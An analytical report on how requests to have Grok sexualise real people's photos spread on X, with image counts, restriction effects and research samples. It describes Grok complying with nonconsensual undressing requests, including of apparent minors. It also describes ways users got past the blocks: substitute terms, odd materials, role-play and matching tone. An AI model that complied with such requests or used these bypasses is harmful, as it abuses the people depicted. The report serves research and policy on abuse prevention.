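# How misuse prompts spread when an AI model can be called publicly on a social network

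## What a publicly callable model is and how a misuse prompt gets copied

A publicly callable model is an AI model that users of a social network can call into a public thread, usually by tagging its account, and that answers in the same thread. The best-known example is Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI introduced in 2023 and later built into his social network X, formerly Twitter. Anyone who reads a thread on X can see both the user's request and Grok's response. Most of these requests are harmless. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) sorted 169,137 of them from the spring of 2025 by purpose. More than half were for information or fact-checking, and only 0.4% were harassment.

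In late December 2025, many users began asking Grok to edit photographs of real people, mostly women, so that they appeared in bikinis, in sexual poses or with their clothes removed. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported estimates that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. Many of the requests looked alike, which suggests that users were copying them from one another. No known study has traced who copied a request from whom, so the evidence for copying is indirect.

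### One public call

On New Year's Eve, Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photo on X of herself in a red dress, in bed with her cat. The next day, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualised photos*, she saw notifications that users were asking Grok to redraw her in a bikini. She thought little of it because she assumed the bot would refuse. But Grok complied, and nearly naked pictures of her were soon circulating on the site.

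Each of those requests was a call, meaning one public request to a publicly callable model. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) divides a call into a context post, an invocation and a response. Here, the context post was Yukari's photo, the invocation was a stranger's short reply tagging Grok, and the response was the edited picture, which Grok posted underneath. Yukari did nothing except publish the photo. In the sample that Bobek and colleagues collected, about 80% of calls were likewise replies to an existing post, and Grok's median response time was under three minutes.

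The three parts often make sense only together. Fontana and colleagues studied conversations from February and March 2026 in which Grok had produced a sexualised image of a real person. In 28.4% of them, the user asked for a specific costume, typically by supplying one picture of the target and another of the outfit and asking Grok to transfer the outfit. The text of such a request can look innocent. Somebody who wants to repeat it needs the reference picture as well as the words, and can find both in the thread.

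A misuse prompt is any request that gets harmful output from the model, whether or not it has to get round a safeguard. In the first days of the wave, a plain instruction was often enough. X announced restrictions on 9 and 14 January 2026, limiting image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers and adding technical blocks on edits that put real people in revealing clothes. After that, rewording mattered more. A workaround is a misuse prompt reworded to get past a block. A variant is a version changed in some detail, such as the costume, but meant to get the same result, and many variants never meet a block. Fontana and colleagues collected all their data after the January restrictions and still found abusive edits throughout the period.

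### From four steps to one

Fake intimate images of real people existed before Grok, but making and sharing them took more work. As Fontana and colleagues describe the older route, a person first had to find a capable tool, such as a "nudifier" app or website or a specially adapted model. The person then had to obtain a photo of the target, upload it, generate the fake in private, and publish it somewhere else. This route had a technical barrier at the start, required somewhere to host the result, and left a gap between making the image and distributing it in which the maker could still stop.

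On X, they argue, these steps have become one. The tool is already on the network, and the photo usually is too, because the target or someone else has posted it. Generating the image also publishes it in the target's replies, where they and their followers are likely to see it. Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit that examined 20,000 Grok images, told AFP that this automatic posting carries a "higher risk of direct harassment" than private apps do.

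PetaPixel's *Sickening Photo Trend on X Sees Women’s Clothing Being Removed by Grok* (2026) relayed reports of users who uploaded photos from outside X just to have Grok edit them, so for some targets, users still had to find a picture. That step was small, though, and the claim that misuse takes less effort seems right in substance.

Needing less effort explains why one person might make more fakes, but the visibility of the instructions better explains why the practice would spread from person to person. On X, the image appears directly below the instruction that produced it, so anyone who sees an abusive image can also see how it was made. With the older method, onlookers saw only the finished image, which didn't reveal the app, the settings, or the number of attempts the maker had used.

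### What an onlooker learns

A user who opens the replies to Yukari's photo first learns that one can ask Grok for such a picture. Yukari herself had guessed that Grok would not comply, and plenty of other users presumably thought the same. One public call with a picture under it is enough to correct that belief.

An onlooker can also copy the exact wording of the request. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* reports that more than half of the requests it collected contained similar or repeated language, and that dozens were nearly identical. This is consistent with copying but doesn't prove it, because two strangers could come up with the same few words independently. Longer identical requests would be much stronger evidence.

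The public response shows whether the request was refused and, if it worked, how well. One woman's case in the AFP report included a request to place her in a scene of sexual violence, and Grok did not comply. A reader of both calls learns roughly where the boundary lies without making an attempt. Some threads also contain corrections. In one conversation that Fontana and colleagues summarise, the user complained about the first picture and asked for a different pose, so an onlooker could learn from that user's trial and error.

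Last, users can see in the thread some signs of whether anyone gets punished. Chan (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* that X said at the time it removed illegal content and permanently suspended accounts. Musk also promised, according to Chan, that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who upload it. Users often saw something different. Deepfake Watch describes an Indian woman, identified as Nisha, who had posted a criticism of the trend. A user then had Grok edit her display picture, the only photo of herself she had uploaded, and got the result within seconds. She reported the image, and X replied that it broke no rules. When she wrote to the user, he answered that even if somebody found him, "what will they do".

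By July 2026, police had arrested several people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases after reports from X, and xAI had sued a user, according to Masnick and Bode in *grok*, the Techdirt blog's file of posts on the model. But an arrest happens weeks or months after the request and away from the thread. When X deletes a call and suspends the account behind it, later readers find nothing there, while the calls that X missed stay up. The requests people can see are therefore disproportionately ones that went unpunished, and this would be true even if enforcement were fairly good.

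Calling the model publicly also exposes the requester, because the account name appears beside the request. Bobek and colleagues suggest that people may hesitate to be seen relying on an AI at all, and they would presumably hesitate more if the request involved sexual abuse. Nisha's case shows that this hesitation did not stop everyone, and an anonymous account probably reduces it considerably.

When a user finds a wording that makes a chatbot produce a harmful image in a private chat, other people learn of it only if the user decides to share it elsewhere. Prompts do spread this way, but readers have only a claim or a screenshot to go on. With a publicly callable model, using a prompt also shares it, though few people may see it. The typical Grok answer in the 2025 sample drew only a few dozen views.

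### Which networks have public answers

X remains the main case. Users there can tag Grok and also AskPerplexity, which belongs to the AI search company Perplexity. The nearest parallel elsewhere is on Threads, Meta's text-based network, where Meta began testing a public account for its assistant, Meta AI, in May 2026. Users can tag the account under other people's posts, and it replies in public. Engadget's *Hey @meta.ai is that true?* likened this design to Grok. The test covered Argentina, Malaysia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Singapore, where users could mute the account but not block it. It was still a test in those five countries on 27 July, when Meta opened private conversations with the assistant to all Threads users, according to The Next Web's *Meta AI arrives in Threads DMs for all users worldwide* (2026).

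Most of Meta's other versions of the assistant are private. It was already available in direct messages on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp (Fielding, 2026, *All Threads users can now DM Meta AI*). Meta has also tried "side chats" on WhatsApp, in which a member of a group asks about the group's conversation and only that member sees the answer. Meta therefore runs the same assistant both publicly and privately, and an onlooker can copy a request only from the public version.

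### The prompt, the picture and the news

Three things can spread from a single call, and reports of the Grok wave tend to confuse them. The first is the output, as when a user reposts an edited picture of Yukari. This spreads the harm to her further, but it creates no new image and requires no access to Grok. The second is the news that Grok complies, which can spread through a newspaper article or an angry post without the picture or the prompt's wording. The third is the prompt itself, which spreads when a second user makes a similar request, often against a new target.

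Sharing a misuse prompt can increase the number of victims, while reposting a picture of one woman does not, because the prompt works on any photo. Each user who copies it can apply it to a classmate or colleague whom no earlier user had heard of.

News that such requests work can produce new requesters even when no one copies a prompt. MustShareNews' *Viral Grok lewding trend causes outrage in Japan* describes two posts on X that drew more than 15 million views each. Some users responded with outrage, and others asked Grok for similar edits. The requesters may have pasted a wording they had seen, or they may have learned only that such requests worked and typed their own. Condemning the practice publicizes it in either case, and blocking one wording would do little to stop users who wrote their own.

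### A vocabulary for spread

Researchers who study how behaviour spreads borrow much of their language from epidemiology. An *exposure* is one occasion on which a user sees a misuse prompt or its result, so someone who scrolls past one edited photo on Monday and another on Tuesday has had two exposures. An *adoption* is a user's first use of a misuse prompt. If the same person first tags Grok with such a prompt on Wednesday, under a colleague's photo, that is an adoption, and a second call on Thursday is repeat use. Reposting a stranger's edited picture does not count as adoption.

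A *cascade* is a chain of adoptions in which later users copy earlier ones. For example, Ben copies Ana's prompt, and Carla, who has never seen Ana's, copies Ben's. Whether a cascade grows depends on its *reproduction number*, R, the average number of new adopters that one adopter produces. If ten adopters lead fifteen other people to try the prompt, R is 1.5, and the next round will be larger still if that rate holds. If the ten lead only five, R is 0.5. At that rate, those five will lead two or three more, and the cascade will soon die out. A cascade shrinks when R is below 1, so a measure against misuse can end it without stopping every copy.

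In *simple contagion*, each exposure has its own independent chance of causing adoption. If that chance is one in a hundred, the tenth exposure is as likely to cause adoption as the first, whether ten people made the calls or one person made them all. In *complex contagion*, adoption becomes much more likely after exposure to several different people. A user might ignore repeated requests by one stranger but join in after seeing three friends make them. Misuse prompts could plausibly follow either pattern. One successful call is enough to show a user that the request works, which removes the obstacle if ignorance was the only one. But if the user already knows this and fears disgrace or suspension, seeing several acquaintances make the request without being punished should have more effect than seeing one person do it.

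An idea can also spread by *broadcast*, where many people take it directly from one widely seen source rather than from each other. On 3 January 2026, Musk shared a Grok image of a toaster wearing a bikini. The post passed 8 million views within a day, and users responded with bikinis on rockets, trucks and historical figures, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk shares Grok-generated bikini toaster pic on X*. If a thousand users all got the idea from Musk's post, there would be a thousand adoptions, but the chain would be only one link long.

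Real episodes mix copying from user to user with broadcasting to a large audience. PetaPixel credits Musk with starting the bikini trend when he had Grok put him in one, after which the trend moved from famous people to ordinary ones. But Masnick and Bode report that Musk was asking Grok to alter a picture another user had already requested, a well-known photo of Ben Affleck with a bikini added. On that account, Musk was himself a copier some way down a chain, and he then broadcast the idea to his enormous following. A daily count of edited images would climb steeply in either case, so distinguishing between them would require knowing which calls each user had seen before making their first.

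## Counts of the image-editing wave on X before, during and after restrictions

Users were asking Grok to undress people months before the wave, and Grok sometimes complied. Dubawa, a West African fact-checking organisation, documented the case of a woman who posted a picture of herself in France on 3 May 2025. By the next day, Grok had edited the picture to remove part of her clothing at another user's request. In August, xAI introduced a "spicy mode" for generating adult content on Grok's website, according to the timeline in AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). On X, requests to undress people escalated throughout December.

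The Quint, an Indian news site, searched X for the start of the winter trend. The earliest successful request it found was posted on 17 December by an account based in Canada. Ten days later, one South East Asian user got Grok to reduce the clothing in pictures under several other people's posts, and by 30 December Grok had received hundreds of such requests. X's search can't return deleted posts, so the Canadian account may not have started the trend.

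Some of the first requests may have been consensual. Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI-made content, said the trend began as self-promotion and then moved to other people's photos, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's Grok is generating sexualized images of real women on X*. If so, the prompts that others first copied did no harm in their original setting.

On 29 December, X launched a feature that let users edit posted images with Grok. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top.

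### Fourteen times as many images

Conger and colleagues reported the best before-and-after figures in The New York Times, using counts from Tweet Binder, a firm that gathers and analyses posts from X. Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts, or about 35,000 a day. In the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, it posted more than 4.4 million, or about 490,000 a day, which is fourteen times as many.

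These totals include harmless pictures. To estimate how many were sexual, the reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January. One model identified images of women, and the other identified sexual images. The reporters then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the images were sexualised images of women, and they call this estimate conservative. That makes 1.8 million in nine days, or 200,000 a day. For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok's account posted that many sexualised images of women roughly every five hours, although a video takes more work to make than a still.

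No one has published a comparable figure for the share of images that were sexualised in the nine days before Musk's posts, so the fourteenfold rise refers to all images. If that share also rose, as seems likely, sexualised images increased more than fourteenfold.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted over eleven days from 29 December. An AI tool classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to the table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That is 65%, which implies about 3 million sexualised images in total, or 273,000 a day.

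The gap between 65% and 41% is too large to be chance, since random sampling error with 20,000 images is less than one percentage point either way. The two groups measured different things. CCDH included men and children, while The Times counted only women. CCDH also classed anyone in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing as sexualised and, as Engadget reported in *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, did not look at the prompts. Its total therefore mixes edits of real people's photos with pictures that Grok made from text alone, and would also include edits that people requested of themselves.

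An earlier sample gives a figure close to The Times's. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, collected 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January without filtering for content, and used a Google model to classify them. Of these, 53% showed people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Multiplying the two gives 43%. A manual check of 100 images supported the model's classifications. But this sample can't show how the number of images changed, because Bouchaud fixed its size in advance.

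CCDH's estimate for children is much less precise than its overall estimate. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of people who looked like children, which CCDH scaled up to about 23,000. Because that count is so small, the true figure could be between roughly 19,000 and 28,000 from sampling error alone, even if the AI tool judged every age correctly.

Genevieve Oh, an independent deepfake researcher, monitored the Grok account for 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). The other five leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour. Oh's rate equals about 161,000 a day, somewhat below The Times's average. She also calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised. If that share applies to the same 24 hours, Grok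 posted about 190,000 images in total that day, compared with The Times's average of 490,000. Either Grok posted far fewer images that day than during the rest of the wave, or Oh's collection missed a large part of its output.

Other groups counted requests instead of images. In an analysis for The Guardian, Peryton Intelligence, a company that studies online hate, counted 199,612 requests on 2 January. Grok would have refused some of these, so the number of images was probably lower. On the same day, Reuters found 102 attempts to put people in bikinis during a ten-minute window, a rate that would give fewer than 15,000 over a full day. Reuters counted only one type of request, but the thirteenfold gap also shows how much the counts depend on the search method.

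The table below gives the main counts per day. The conversion assumes that a measured hour was typical of its day, which is a big assumption because use falls when people are asleep.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conger and colleagues | 22–30 December | All Grok images | 35,000 |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December–8 January | All Grok images | 490,000 |
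| Conger and colleagues | 31 December–8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 200,000 |
| CCDH | Eleven days from 29 December | Sexualised images of anyone | 273,000 |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours, 5–6 January | Suggestive or nudifying images | 161,000 |
| Peryton Intelligence | 2 January | Requests | 200,000 |

The groups' estimates agree fairly well, given how different their methods were. Grok probably posted between 150,000 and 300,000 sexualised images a day during the first week of January. Peryton's figure suggests that the peak may have been on 2 January, but this is less certain because no two of these groups measured the same thing on different days.

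### Repeated wording and escalating threads

The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a non-profit that investigates online abuse, collected 1,625 requests for abusive edits over one hour on 7 January. Of these, 1,168 targeted women and 457 targeted men. Almost all the requests about women were sexual. Those about men were more often meant to humiliate, for example by putting the target in a degrading outfit or turning him into a racial caricature.

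More than half of the requests in this collection shared similar or repeated language, but selection bias, which CIR acknowledges, weakens this finding. Limits on access to X's data forced CIR to search by theme and keyword, and posts found that way look alike because they contain the same search terms. A day or two earlier, Oh had found about 6,700 images an hour, so CIR's search may have caught only about a quarter of the activity, and the rest may have been more varied. It would be better to draw a random sample of requests and then measure how similar they are.

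Unusual requests are better evidence of copying than common ones, such as asking for a bikini, which many people could think of independently. Copyleaks, CCDH and the reporters who interviewed one victim all came across requests or images in which the same household item replaced swimwear. Many strangers are less likely to have thought of that separately, but it is possible, since using the item as skimpy swimwear is an old joke.

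Users also built on each other's requests within a thread. The victim in that interview, a 23-year-old student whom The Star calls Maddie, had posted a photo of herself with her boyfriend at a bar. One stranger asked Grok to remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and a second asked it to replace the bikini with something more revealing. Copyleaks' *Follow-Up* (2026) describes the same pattern in pictures of celebrities, which often began with swimwear and became more graphic as more users joined in. The company saw this as both collaboration and competition. Bouchaud documented a case in which users responded to a teenager's innocent request for a picture of herself with a series of degrading and sexual requests, and Grok carried out all of them.

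In such threads, the later users had clearly seen the earlier results, which a count of similar wordings can't establish. But most of these users were escalating the abuse of one person, and the threads don't show whether they later tried the prompt on someone new.

Explicit coaching happened mostly away from X. Indicator, a publication on digital deception, cites reporting that Telegram users traded tips on making convincing sexual deepfakes with Grok, and The Quint found users sharing prompts on Reddit and Discord. One Telegram user complained that too many people were using Grok under women's posts, which would ruin the method for everyone, and thought it should be done in private groups. His concern was reasonable, because public calls attract journalists and regulators as well as new users.

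### What could have caused the jump

The Times's figures resemble an interrupted time series, a study that tracks one measure before and after an event to look for a change, such as monthly road deaths before and after a new speed limit. The method works well if there are many measurements on both sides of the event and nothing else important happens around the same time. The Times published two nine-day totals, and much else happened in the same few days.

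One possible cause is a change in Grok itself. X launched the edit feature only two days before Musk's posts, and Chan reported that Grok apparently began granting a large number of such requests in late December. According to a CNN report cited by Indicator, the surge also followed a meeting at which Musk expressed frustration with the restrictions on Grok's image and video generation. If xAI had loosened those restrictions, more requests would have succeeded even if users had asked for the same things as before. Grok had already complied with some requests in May, but those cases don't show how often it refused.

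The wave may have begun before Musk's posts. Conger and colleagues wrote that interest "exploded" with those posts, but the posts can't explain the hundreds of requests that The Quint found by 30 December. The totals may also point to an earlier start. CCDH counted 4.6 million images from 29 December on, and The Times counted 4.4 million from 31 December on. If the two counts covered the same posts and ended at the same time, Grok posted about 200,000 images on 29 and 30 December, or about 100,000 a day, compared with 16,000 a day over the previous week.

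 This subtraction is rough, because both totals are rounded and CCDH's count may have run into 9 January, but it fits The Quint's findings.

News coverage came slightly too late to have started the wave, but it could have helped sustain it, as could angry user posts, such as the two about a Japanese princess that led to further requests. X was also unusually busy. Its head of product said on 6 January that four days of heavy traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. He did not mention the images, and other big stories, such as the capture of Venezuela's president, were drawing people to the site that week. More visitors would mean more calls of every kind, but they are unlikely to account for a fourteenfold increase.

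Copying could explain the slow build-up in December, the escalation within threads and perhaps the repeated wording. It could also produce the jump in volume, since a number of requesters that grows by half every twelve hours will be fourteen times as large in a little over three days. But a broadcast could produce the same jump without any copying between users. If one post reached 20 million people and one in a hundred of them started making two or three images a day, Grok's output would rise by 400,000 to 600,000 images a day, compared with the actual rise of about 455,000.

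It is hard to tell copying from broadcast by the shape of the curve. Copying should produce a gradual climb, and a single broadcast should produce a sudden step. But Musk posted repeatedly, and hundreds of other large accounts and news outlets joined in, which would produce many small steps close enough together to look like a gradual climb.

A count of images can also rise without any new users, because existing users can make more. The 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample came from 8,500 users, and Copyleaks found one person who made about 50 sexualised images of women in workplace settings on 3 January alone.

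Most plausibly, a permissive model made the requests work, small-scale copying spread them in late December, and Musk and the ensuing outrage then brought them to a huge audience. The evidence for this order is mostly the dates of events, and it doesn't show how many adoptions each cause produced.

X's own records could settle much of this, because they show which posts its recommender system selected for each user's feed. On 8 January, the European Commission extended an order that requires X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to AI Forensics. Later that month, the Commission opened a formal investigation into Grok on X and widened an older one into X's recommender system. Canada's privacy commissioner concluded in June 2026 that Grok's image generation had broken privacy law, but no regulator is known to have concluded that the recommender drove the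 wave.

### The paywall

X seems to have begun by blocking certain phrases. By 6 January, Copyleaks was seeing users try to get around this by replacing explicit terms with indirect ones or naming odd materials instead of garments. Many of these attempts worked.

On the night of 8 to 9 January, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. AI Forensics found that verified users, who mostly pay for that status, had accounted for 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users had carried on as before and everyone else had stopped, output would have fallen by 78%, from about 490,000 images a day to about 108,000. Conger and colleagues report that the limit reduced the number of images significantly, but give no count for each of the following days. Some free users may have subscribed to continue, and some of the decline might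 have happened without the limit. On 9 January, Indicator was already predicting that the trend would probably fade.

The paywall could also be used to test whether paying users had been copying free users. It removed most of the public examples that paying users had been seeing but left their own access in place. If many of them had been copying, fewer paying users should have made their first request after 9 January; if they had been acting on their own, the number should have stayed about the same. Nobody has published a comparison of paying users' first requests before and after that date.

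Critics objected that X was now selling access to a tool for abuse. Refuge, a British charity for women who have experienced domestic abuse, called the change "the monetisation of abuse". Its head of technology-facilitated abuse, Emma Pickering, acknowledged that the limit might slightly reduce volume and make users easier to trace. In a separate audit of 43 incidents, cited by Fontana and colleagues, Lefkowitz argued that X had made money from the feature without dealing with the underlying risk.

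CIR shares the objection but takes traceability more seriously. People who pay usually have to give billing details, so they are easier to identify and find it harder to return under a new account after a ban. This effect is weaker because X also accepts some payments in cryptocurrency, but CIR argues that most casual users wouldn't go to the trouble of paying that way.

Judging by the 22% figure, the restriction probably had more than a marginal effect on volume, because most of the images had come from non-paying users. But traceability deters people only if X acts on it, and X had a poor record of doing so. When Maddie reported another post by one of the users who had edited her photo, X replied that the post broke no rules. The users who kept their access may also have had the most reason to continue. X shares revenue with some paying subscribers whose posts attract attention, and The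 Quint reports that subscribers expecting these payments kept posting such images without facing action.

### The block of 14 January

On 14 January, X announced that it would stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* explains that the ban on these edits applied worldwide, while X blocked newly generated images of the same kind only where they are illegal.

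AI Forensics measured the change most clearly. Around half of the Grok images in its sample from late December and New Year's Day showed people in minimal attire. By 13 and 14 January, the share was below 10%. The paywall doesn't readily explain this fall, because removing free users should reduce the number of images but change the share only if paying users asked for different things than free users did.

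The drop is also hard to attribute to the announced block, because AI Forensics took its measurement on the day of the announcement and the day before. X may have introduced the new filters before announcing them, which is how AI Forensics interprets the result. Users may also have been losing interest, or have given up after repeated refusals. A comparison of only two periods can't show how much each factor contributed.

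Together, the two measures may have greatly reduced the number of sexualized images that appeared in public. If output did fall to 108,000 images a day, and fewer than 10% of those showed people in minimal attire, then at most 11,000 such images appeared each day, compared with about 260,000 at the height of the wave. The real number could be quite different, since no one published the volume for mid-January. Reuters reporters who tested Grok after the restrictions also found that its public account was no longer producing the same flood of sexualized images, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

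The block still had gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now largely ignored requests for bikinis but would put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The Quint reported that on 23 January some paying subscribers could still get undressed pictures, and that other users had moved on to changing women's body size, hair or race. Lefkowitz's audit identified substitute terms that users adopted to get past the safeguards. Earlier, just after the paywall came in, CIR's analysts took only fifteen minutes to find two workarounds that people were using to make child sexual abuse material, and a way to keep other abusive images from being deleted.

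Fontana and colleagues found that about 3% of Grok's public image conversations in February and March still produced intimate images of real people. They counted only cases in which a user explicitly asked for such an image and Grok complied, so this figure can't be compared with the 41% or 65% from January to measure a decline.

### What stayed open

The January restrictions applied mainly to Grok's public account. After the paywall, free users could still use X's edit button and Grok's website and app. CIR found that the website required no login or proof of age, and a CIR staff member used it to edit a childhood photo of themselves to show them in a bikini. xAI did not limit image generation on the website and app to paying users until March.

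The material on the website was often worse than anything on X. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, including deepfakes of politicians and images of people who appeared to be minors. It also reported on such use with WIRED on 7 January, the day before the paywall, so some people were already using the website this way. There is no count of how many moved there because of the restrictions.

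Restricting the public account could slow the spread of misuse prompts even if every existing user switched to the website, because private requests are harder to copy. Someone who makes an abusive image in private can still do just as much harm to the person in it, particularly if they post it afterwards.

The separation was incomplete, however. Grok's website lets users create public links to what they make. In June 2026, WIRED looked through hundreds of these links and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos made without consent, many showing famous women. Some had appeared on X only days earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

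## What samples of public calls to Grok show about audience and repeat use

Image counts don't show how many people saw each request to Grok or whether the same users kept coming back. Four research teams have sampled public calls in enough detail to partly answer these questions. Bobek and colleagues collected requests and replies in the spring of 2025, soon after users could first call Grok on X. For *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected about 1.1 million posts from threads in which Grok took part. For *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) took a smaller sample but checked each reply's view count after 48 hours. Only Fontana and colleagues looked specifically for sexualised edits.

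| Sample | Period | Size | How they collected it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bobek and colleagues | 7 March–28 May 2025 | 169,137 request–reply pairs | Searched X's official data service for Grok replies, minute by minute |
| Migliarini and colleagues | March–early October 2025 | 182,707 threads | Searched an outside data service in six-hour blocks, then traced each thread upwards from Grok's reply |
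| Mei and colleagues | 15 August–17 November 2025 | 41,735 interactions, English only | Took 500 conversations a day from X's official data service |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February–27 March 2026 | About 2 million conversations | Loaded Grok's public replies page at random times from ten research accounts |

None of these samples covers the wave itself, though Bouchaud's collection for the last week of December comes closest. All four start from Grok's replies, so they leave out calls that got no reply, and Mei and colleagues found that Grok answered only about 62% of the posts that tagged it. The samples also lack deleted posts, which probably include some of the worst.

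In late 2025, Fontana and colleagues asked X for research access to data under the European Union's Digital Services Act, but X declined. They used the replies page instead and acknowledged that this probably broke X's rules.

### Most replies reach few people

In the spring 2025 sample, the median Grok reply had 44 impressions (times X displayed it) and no likes, reposts or replies. Mei and colleagues found smaller audiences that autumn, with a median of 20 views after 48 hours. About 95% of the replies they checked had no reposts.

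Public calls to Grok probably reach few readers, largely because most are replies in existing threads. Replies made up 79.8% of calls in the spring 2025 sample and, as Bouchaud reports, 95.3% in late December, when nearly all of them were under somebody else's post. Readers usually have to open a thread to find a reply, and many never do. In the autumn sample, the median call came 7.8 hours after the post that started the thread, when most readers had probably moved on. Half of the callers had 184 followers or fewer.

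A few replies get far more views than the rest. The mean in the autumn sample was 147 views, seven times the median. The less-viewed half of the replies can therefore account for at most 7% of all views, so the Grok replies people come across are nearly always from the other half.

Migliarini and colleagues compared Grok's replies with human replies, leaving out the first post of each thread. Human replies received an average of 54.5 likes and 4.5 replies, compared with 38.8 likes and 2.6 replies for Grok's. After adjusting for the popularity of each conversation, they estimated an "engagement gap" in which Grok's posts received 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than human posts.

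The averages are far higher than in the autumn sample, where Grok replies averaged 0.78 likes. This is most likely because Migliarini and colleagues' search favoured busy threads, a possibility they acknowledge. Their comparison of Grok with humans in the same conversation should still hold, but the absolute numbers don't describe a typical call.

The engagement gap is also weak evidence about how often people copy requests, because someone can read a request, see that it worked and try it under a different post without liking or answering the original. Views measure exposure better than likes do, but the published comparison doesn't include them.

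### Getting past safeguards with a change of tone

Migliarini and colleagues also ran automatic toxicity detectors over Grok's text replies. The detectors flagged 366 replies, or 0.09%, mostly for obscene or generally toxic language. Three people read every flagged reply and looked at what had led to it. In some cases, the user had told Grok to play a character, and Grok did so at the expense of its usual limits. For example, one user asked Grok to translate a message about deadly floods in Nepal in the voice of a rapper, and the translation was full of swear words. In other cases, the user swore at Grok, and Grok answered in the same tone.

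Most of these examples are fairly mild. The researchers found no case of Grok complying with a directly dangerous request, such as one for bomb-making instructions. But the true share of harmful output is probably higher than 0.09%. X may have removed the worst replies before the researchers collected them, and a detector that looks for offensive language can miss a harmful answer that is politely worded. The detectors also did not examine images.

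These methods need little skill, which is the important finding for the spread of misuse. Anyone who sees Grok drop its limits while playing a character can remember the idea and later put it in their own words, apply it to a new target, or translate it into another language, without understanding why it works. Some other ways of defeating a model's safeguards are harder to reuse because they depend on a long passage of text that the user must save and copy closely, since changing it may break it.

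Ordinary calls are often just as simple. *Fact-check?* (2026) describes the wording of requests to verify posts on X as almost always a bare "is this true?". Simpler prompts could spread faster from user to user, but their repetition is weaker evidence that they spread that way.

### Sexualised edits after the restrictions

Fontana and colleagues collected their sample of 2 million conversations after the January restrictions. Only 51,477 of them, or 2.5%, contained an image from Grok. In late December, Bouchaud had found that at least a quarter of posts tagging Grok asked for an image. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first counts images and the second counts requests, but image-making had almost certainly become a much smaller part of Grok's public use.

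The researchers could still retrieve the images in 50,041 of these conversations. They had Qwen3.5, an AI model that can read text and images, judge whether the user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and whether Grok had complied. The model flagged 2,643 conversations. One researcher reviewed all of them and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user seemed to be asking for a picture of themselves. Without those cases, the share is 2.94%.

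The range from 2.94% to 3.05% therefore reflects two ways of counting, and the real uncertainty is larger. Chance alone could move the figure by about 0.15 percentage points either way, and classification mistakes could move it further. To test the model, three researchers independently labelled 200 conversations, half of which the model had classed as abusive and half as harmless, and took the majority label as correct. The model found more than 98% of the abusive requests in this test, missing about one.

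The model missed one case in a sample of 100 conversations it had left unflagged. If it missed 1% of all the unflagged conversations, which numbered more than 47,000, there were about 470 further cases and the true share was closer to 4%. A single miss is too little evidence to estimate the rate, so the researchers' view that few cases escaped them is less secure than it looks. The 1,436 conversations whose images had disappeared matter less, because the overall share would still be below 6% even if all of them were abusive.

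Abusive edits appeared throughout the five weeks, so the average doesn't come from a single burst. They made up a low single-digit percentage of image conversations on most days, with several days above 4% and one slightly above 6%. The researchers had no comparable data from before the restrictions, so they couldn't tell whether the practice was growing or shrinking during those weeks.

Mei and colleagues counted about 13,000 Grok replies an hour in autumn 2025. If Grok was still posting at that rate in early 2026, Fontana and colleagues caught about one reply in six, and the true number of these edits was roughly 200 to 300 a day. The estimate for early January was at least 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. The January researchers used a much looser definition, and Grok's overall volume may have changed, but neither is likely to explain a gap of several hundredfold. Public abuse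 had probably fallen a great deal, though it had not stopped.

Most of the confirmed requests asked Grok to change the target's clothes. About 60% asked for something more revealing, 54% for a sexualised outfit and 42% for clothing to be removed. These categories overlap, and three quarters of the conversations fitted at least two of the researchers' eleven. Some requests also asked for props or effects such as wetness (25.5%), a different pose or camera angle (20.2%), altered fabric (14.7%) or enlarged body parts (10.3%).

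Only 5.2% specifically asked for swimwear, although bikinis had been the best-known request of the January wave. This fits Conger and colleagues' finding that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis after the block. Users may have switched to variants that still worked. Bikinis may also have always been a smaller share of requests than the news coverage suggested, but nobody has published a comparable breakdown for January to check this against.

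### A small group of repeat requesters

The 1,526 confirmed cases came from 839 users, or 4.2% of everyone in the sample who had asked for an image. Most of these users (669) made only one such request. The other 170 made 857, or 56.2% of the total. The nine most active users made 309, an average of 34 each.

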